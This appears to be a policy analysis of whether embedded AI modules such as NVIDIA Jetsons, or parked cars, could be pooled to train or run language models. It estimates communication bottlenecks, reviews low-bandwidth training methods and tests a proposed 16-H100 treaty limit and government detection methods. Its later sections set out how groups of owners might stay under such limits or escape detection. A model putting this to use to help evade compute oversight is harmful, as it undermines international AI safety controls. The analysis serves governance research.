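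| Dense 16-bit operations per second | 989 trillion | about 480 trillion | 1,036 trillion |
| Memory | 80 GB | 400 GB | 512 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3,350 GB/s | 2,560 GB/s | 1,092 GB/s |
| Maximum power | 700 W | 1,000 W | 520 W |
| Price | about $31,000 | about €17,000 | about $14,000, at the kits' launch price |
| Link from each chip, both directions | 900 GB/s | 0.25 GB/s | 25 GB/s |

The modules compare surprisingly well with an H100 except on link speed, in the last row. They have five or six times the memory and cost less, although the prices exclude the network and, for the Orin NX, the carrier boards. Thor also uses less power. But an H100's links to neighbouring chips are 3,600 times as fast as the Orin NX's Ethernet port and 36 times as fast as Thor's ports.

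A builder could speed up the Orin NX's network link by connecting a network card to its PCI Express lanes, which are usually used for a storage drive. A 10-gigabit card would be ten times as fast as the built-in port, but every module would then cost more, produce more heat and have another part that could fail.

Thor's weak point is its memory bandwidth. For the same amount of arithmetic, its memory can supply less than a third as much data as an H100's, so its processor will more often have to wait for data. The 40 per cent assumed for Thor is therefore probably optimistic.

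### One step of training

A language model with 500 million parameters is small enough for every Orin NX to hold a full copy, along with the 8 gigabytes of data that training needs. In the simplest form of shared training, each module processes different text and calculates how the parameters should change. All the modules then average their changes before starting the next step.

Suppose 51 modules, enough to match one H100 in training, process 500,000 tokens in each step. Each step takes 6 × 500 million × 500,000 = 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations, which the modules can complete in about 3.8 seconds.

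The changes take two bytes per parameter, or 1 gigabyte in all. In the usual averaging method, every module sends about 2 gigabytes and receives the same amount, because it first helps add up the changes and then collects the result. At 125 megabytes per second in each direction, this takes about 16 seconds. Good software can do some of the averaging during the arithmetic, but without that overlap the modules would compute for only a fifth of the time. A single H100 would finish the step in 3.8 seconds because it doesn't have to exchange changes with other chips.

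Four Thor modules could average the same model's changes in about an eighth of a second, so the links between them would barely slow training. The links would slow a large cluster more. If 800 modules trained the 8-billion-parameter model in steps of 4 million tokens, each step would take about 2.3 seconds of arithmetic and 2.6 seconds of averaging. Unless the modules did some of both at the same time, the 100-day run would take about 210 days. Each module would also need a memory-saving version of the training method, because the usual version would fill all 128 gigabytes of its memory.

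Fine-tuning with LoRA avoids most of the problem, because the modules only need to average changes to a small set of extra parameters. Exchanging the changes to 40 million parameters takes little more than a second, even over the Orin NX's slow port. By comparison, 25 modules processing 100,000 tokens per step would spend about 25 seconds computing each step.

### Generating text

A language model generates one token at a time, and for each token the computer has to read nearly all the model's parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 35 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. An H100 can read that in about 10 milliseconds, so it can generate at most about 96 tokens per second for one user.

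One way for 25 Orin NX modules to share the model is for each to hold a few of its layers and pass its result to the next module. Each result is only about 16 kilobytes, so the Ethernet link is fast enough. But with one user, the modules have to work one after another, and reading the whole model still takes about 340 milliseconds. That user would get about three tokens per second, however many modules the owner added. With 25 users, the modules could all work at once and produce about 70 tokens per second in total.

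In the second, the modules split every layer and read their shares at the same time, which takes only 14 milliseconds per token. But they have to combine their results twice in each of the model's 80 layers, or 160 times per token, so the delay in each exchange matters more than the amount of data. If each exchange over Ethernet took half a millisecond, the exchanges would add 80 milliseconds per token, and the modules would produce about 11 tokens per second.

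In *EdgeShard*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested a cluster of 12 Jetson AGX Orins, two Orin NX modules and a computer with an RTX 3090 gaming card. One AGX Orin running a 7-billion-parameter model at 32 bits took about 140 milliseconds per token, almost exactly the time needed to read the model from memory. Sharing the work between machines cut this to 76 milliseconds, partly because of the gaming card. The cluster also ran a 70-billion-parameter model too large for any one of its machines, but each token took about three seconds. Compressing the parameters to 4 bits would make the model run much faster.

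Many models don't need a pool of chips to run. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, has 117 billion parameters and takes up about 60 gigabytes, but it uses only about 5 billion of those parameters for each token. The whole model fits in one Thor's memory, and the chip's memory bandwidth would allow at most roughly 100 tokens per second. Scher and colleagues estimate that training this model took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations. Although one Thor can run the model, it would need well over a thousand years to train it.

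### Training over slow links

Engineers have found ways to train models with much less communication between chips. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups average their changes. If the groups exchange results every 100 steps instead of every step, the links between them carry about a hundredth of the data. Compressing the changes reduces the amount of data further.

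In late 2024 Prime Intellect, an American company, used a version of this method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens. Up to 14 machines, each with eight H100s, took part across three continents. They exchanged results about every 38 minutes and spent 83 per cent of the time computing, or 96 per cent when all the machines were in the United States.

Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model from 2026, is much larger. About 20 participants at a time trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections, each using eight of NVIDIA's newer B200 accelerators. The machines alternated between computing for about 20 minutes and exchanging data for about 70 seconds, so they were computing about 94 per cent of the time.

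These results make slow links a much weaker defence against pooling than they were a few years ago. Both connections were slower than the Orin NX's Ethernet port for at least some participants. But the eight accelerators in each machine exchanged data through very fast links, which a pool of Jetsons would lack, so each machine could hold a complete copy of the model. Training a 72-billion-parameter model by the ordinary method takes 1,152 gigabytes of memory. That is the entire memory of nine Thors or 72 Orin NX modules, and the modules in each group would have to exchange data constantly.

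In *Protocol Models* (2025), Ramasinghe and colleagues at Pluralis Research split a single model between computers and compressed the data passing from one part to the next by up to 99 per cent. They report training models with billions of parameters over links as slow as 80 megabits per second, with results that matched those of a system using 100-gigabit links. The Orin NX's port is more than ten times as fast as the 80-megabit links.

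The large number of participants is another obstacle. When many groups train separately and then average their changes, some of their work cancels out or overlaps, so the model learns less from each token. The runs with 14 machines and 20 participants provide little evidence of how a pool of 11,000 modules would perform. Nobody seems to have trained even a mid-sized language model on thousands of embedded modules.

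Reinforcement learning may suit a pool better. A model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to favour the better ones. Most of the computing goes into generating attempts, which separate computers can do independently. In 2025 Prime Intellect trained the 32-billion-parameter INTELLECT-2 this way, with volunteers' computers generating attempts and a central group of accelerators updating the model. A Thor has enough memory to run a model of that size and generate attempts. The developer would still need data-centre accelerators for the updates, so the pool would add to a data centre's computing power instead of replacing it.

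Training Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ operations, or 0.5% of the 10²⁶ in the table's frontier run. The methods already work for mid-sized models on good hardware, but frontier training on robot computers is still far beyond that.

### Parked cars as a data centre

The largest potential pool of small AI computers is in cars. In October 2025 Elon Musk suggested that Tesla could use its parked cars for inference. He said that 100 million cars with a kilowatt of AI computing each would supply 100 gigawatts, and that the cars would already have the necessary power and cooling.

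A million cars with Drive Thor, each about a quarter as fast as an H100, would have the nominal speed of 250,000 H100s. Cars also avoid some of the cost of a data centre, and a carmaker, unlike a smuggler, can install software on all of them at once.

The cars would be suited to answering separate questions, each using a model that fits on one car's computer. At 100 megabits per second, a car could download a 60-gigabyte model in 80 minutes and then exchange only text. A larger model would have to be split across several cars, and a 20-millisecond delay between them would slow its output if they had to communicate dozens of times per token.

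Car owners would want payment, since running a one-kilowatt computer for ten hours uses 10 kilowatt-hours, enough to drive an electric car about 60 kilometres. Someone may also need the car before the work is finished. The AI developer would be putting its model and its customers' questions on computers in strangers' driveways. Encryption would help protect them, but a determined owner could spend months attacking the hardware.

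Training would be much harder. A home connection uploading at 20 megabits per second would take nearly two hours to send one full set of changes for an 8-billion-parameter model. Compression could shorten that considerably, but owners also drive their cars away without warning. Musk's suggestion was a projection for a future fleet, and he offered no test results.

The November 2026 rule on remote access wouldn't cover a fleet like this as long as its chips stayed exempt. A Chinese carmaker could therefore offer inference from its customers' cars without coming near the rule's limit. For now, though, gaming cards in a building would be far easier to manage than chips spread across customers' cars.

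### A treaty limit of 16 H100s

Export rules restrict who may buy chips. Scher and colleagues propose an international agreement that would also restrict how many anyone may have in one place, with a limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴.

The limit of 16 H100s equals about 253,000 in total processing performance, which an owner could reach with 61 Thor modules or 403 Orin NX modules. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 16 H100s could carry out 10²² operations, the level at which a run requires approval, in about 18 days. They would need about five years to reach 10²⁴, the level at which runs are banned. An owner who stayed within the limit could therefore complete a run that requires approval, but could hardly complete a banned one alone.

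Sixty such owners working together could reach 10²⁴ operations in a month. INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B were both trained on computers in different places and fell between the two thresholds, so such groups can already do runs large enough to need approval. The proposed agreement bans the run as well as the cluster, so the owners would be violating it, but inspectors would have to find them to enforce it.

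A limit on speed also doesn't account for the Jetsons' large memory. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. If the limit also capped memory at that amount, 11 Thor modules would exceed it with 1,408 gigabytes, even though their combined speed is less than that of three H100s.

| Limit equal to 16 H100s | Most Thor modules allowed | Most Orin NX modules allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Speed only | 61 | 403 |
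| Memory only | 10 | 80 |

The memory limit would make sense for running models, because the 1,408 gigabytes in 11 Thors can hold a model with more than 2 trillion parameters at 4 bits each. It makes much less sense for training, because 11 Thors would train a model slowly. The limit would also cover ordinary businesses, such as a warehouse with 11 robots that each contain a Thor. A workable rule would have to define when separate machines count as one cluster, as the 4A003 measure does. That definition couldn't simply exclude machines connected by Ethernet, because the recent training runs worked well over the internet.

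*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses leaving some chips out of such an agreement, as the American export rules do. If negotiators copied the American data-centre test, the agreement would not cover Jetsons or most gaming cards.

Scher and Thiergart also consider limiting the links instead. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast connections inside the group and a very slow one to the outside. The slow link would have to carry the text that users send and receive but be too slow for the model updates that training produces. An inference server handling 20,000 tokens per second sends about 80 kilobytes per second, while INTELLECT-1's machines averaged several megabytes per second. A limit could still fit between the two, but better compression keeps narrowing the gap. A Jetson's Ethernet port is much faster than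 either figure.

### Whether anyone would notice a pool

Scher and colleagues think governments could find large collections of AI chips because the chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier training takes thousands of them. Governments could combine sales records, electricity data, inspections and tips from staff. Most of this also applies to a pool of Jetson modules with frontier-scale computing power, because building one would take a large part of NVIDIA's production, and 1.5 million Orin NX modules would draw up to 60 megawatts.

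A pool for a mid-sized model would be much harder to spot. Eight hundred Thors draw about 100 kilowatts, no more than many supermarkets. By comparison, Ansari notes that training BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. The Thors would cost about $2.8 million at the launch price of the kits, and companies that claim to make robots could buy them in dozens of orders.

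Ansari says that electricity use and infrared images can reveal large data centres, but that nobody has published how often power monitoring would mistake other computing for AI training. Software has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from measurements inside cloud data centres whose operators cooperated. Researchers haven't systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise their work, and its accuracy falls when the work is spread over several providers. Scher and Thiergart also expect hidden data centres to be hard to detect, and would rather track the chips from the factory.

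Jetsons are not tracked from the factory, but a buyer who wants to train models has better choices that are equally exempt. The RTX 4090 D scores slightly higher than a Thor and has nearly four times its memory bandwidth. NVIDIA's DGX Spark desktop has the same 128 gigabytes of memory as a Thor, plus a 200-gigabit network connection that NVIDIA advertises for linking two Sparks. Both also have software support for the kind of work a pool of chips would do, while a Jetson's software is designed mainly for robots and cameras.
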